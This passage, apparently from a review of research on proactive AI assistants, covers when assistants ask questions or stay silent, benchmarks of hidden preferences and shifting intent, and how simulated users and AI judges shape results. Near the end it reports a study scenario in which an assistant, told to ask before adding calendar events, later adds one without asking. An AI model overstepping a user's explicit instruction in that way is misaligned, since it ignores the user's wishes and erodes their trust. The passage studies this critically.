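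Training on real data helped much more than training on synthetic data. Llama 3.1 8B started at 57.3%, rose to 62.1% after training on synthetic examples, and reached 74.0% after training on 741 real ones. This may be partly because people ask for help in bursts. On a scale from 0 (random timing) to 1 (extreme bursts), the volunteers scored 0.787, while a language model deciding when to ask for help at the same candidate times scored 0.166.

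Opening an AI tool is only a rough sign that a user needs help. A user may be stuck and not think to ask, or may open a chatbot when they don't want to be interrupted.

### Asking now for later

An assistant that works for someone for months may also need facts that don't matter today. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) give 20 invented users a total of 284 hidden preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The assistant can ask questions while it helps each user with everyday tasks. Later, when the user is offline, it must make decisions that depend on those preferences. The benchmark has no POMDP to solve, and what the assistant knows about the user is in the transcripts of earlier sessions.

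By default, the eight models Wu and colleagues tested made 15.0–23.7% of the later decisions correctly. When given the relevant preference, they made 82.5–96.7% correctly. The gap is large partly because the researchers kept only preferences that a helpful assistant would be likely to violate by accident.

Telling the eight models they could ask about lasting preferences raised their scores by at most 11.9 points, and six of them still asked almost no questions. When instructed to ask one question per session, seven did, but only 6–10% of their questions uncovered a hidden preference.

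When questions are this poor, staying quiet may be reasonable. Suppose a question has an 8% chance of uncovering a preference, and knowing that preference raises the chance of getting one later decision right from 20% to 70% (roughly how often these models used what they had learned). Asking then adds 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 correct decisions on average, so it is worthwhile only if one correct decision is worth at least the bother of 25 questions. In real life a preference can matter many times, which makes the question more valuable. The assistant also needs to choose better questions.

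An assistant that keeps transcripts may still use them badly, particularly if the user changes their mind. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned ordinary test questions into conversations in which the user added details, revised them and switched tasks. The final question was the same as in the original test. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. A POMDP can model the chance that the user's goal changes and update its belief accordingly, whereas these language models have to work out from the whole conversation which statements still apply.

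### What silence hides

An assistant finds out whether the user wants something by proposing it, but if it stays silent, it usually learns nothing about whether it should have spoken. The assistant that stopped asking because it inferred that its user never answered had the same problem.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 proposals, of which the user accepts 80, and stays silent on 900 other occasions. If the user needed help on 20 of those occasions, the assistant met 80% of their needs, but if they needed help on 320, it met only 20%. Its records, including its acceptance rate, look the same in both cases. Training on those records can't correct its failures to step in, because they contain no examples of missed needs.

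Benchmarks avoid this by fixing the needs in advance. For example, Wu and colleagues tie each hidden preference to a later decision, so they can tell how failing to ask harmed that decision. In real use, nobody has a list of the user's needs. In their survey, Tang and colleagues therefore call for counterfactual evidence, which shows what would have happened if the assistant had made the other choice.

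The assistant could estimate how many needs it misses by making a proposal on a random 10% of the occasions when it would normally stay silent. If the user accepts 9 of 90 such proposals, the assistant has probably been missing about 90 needs in every 900 silences. The other 81 proposals would be unwanted interruptions. Random proposals would be acceptable for small suggestions but not for actions that are hard to undo, such as giving someone's report to a colleague.

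### Users who never get tired

Simulated users allow researchers to test both choices without bothering anyone, but the results depend on who plays the user. Nathani and colleagues repeated 50 of their tasks with three different models in that role:

| Model playing the user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals accepted | Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success | Gemini 3 Flash's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
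| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.5% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.0% | 36.5% | 44.5% |

The paper concludes that the assistants' ranking stays the same across users. This is nearly true for acceptance rates but not for success, where Claude leads Gemini with one user, ties with another and trails with the third.

Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not capture tiredness, mood or multitasking, and don't differ in how much they trust an assistant. An assistant that learns from such users has little incentive to interrupt only when it matters. With real people, the burden of interruptions can build up, as it did with the unnecessary prompts in the handwashing trial.

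People may also take offence at help that a simulation would count as a success. In one of Oh and colleagues' scenarios, the user has told the assistant to ask before adding anything to the calendar. It asks the first time but later adds a study session without asking, at a suitable time with no conflicts. Across such cases, participants' trust fell by 1.86 points on average on a five-point scale when the assistant stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it started again. In sequences where the assistant overstepped once and then went back to asking, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

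Language models that judged the assistants in Proactivity-Gym were more lenient. Their trust ratings correlated strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) and depended less on whether the assistant had overstepped. A developer who relies on such judges could therefore train an assistant that does good work but loses people's trust.
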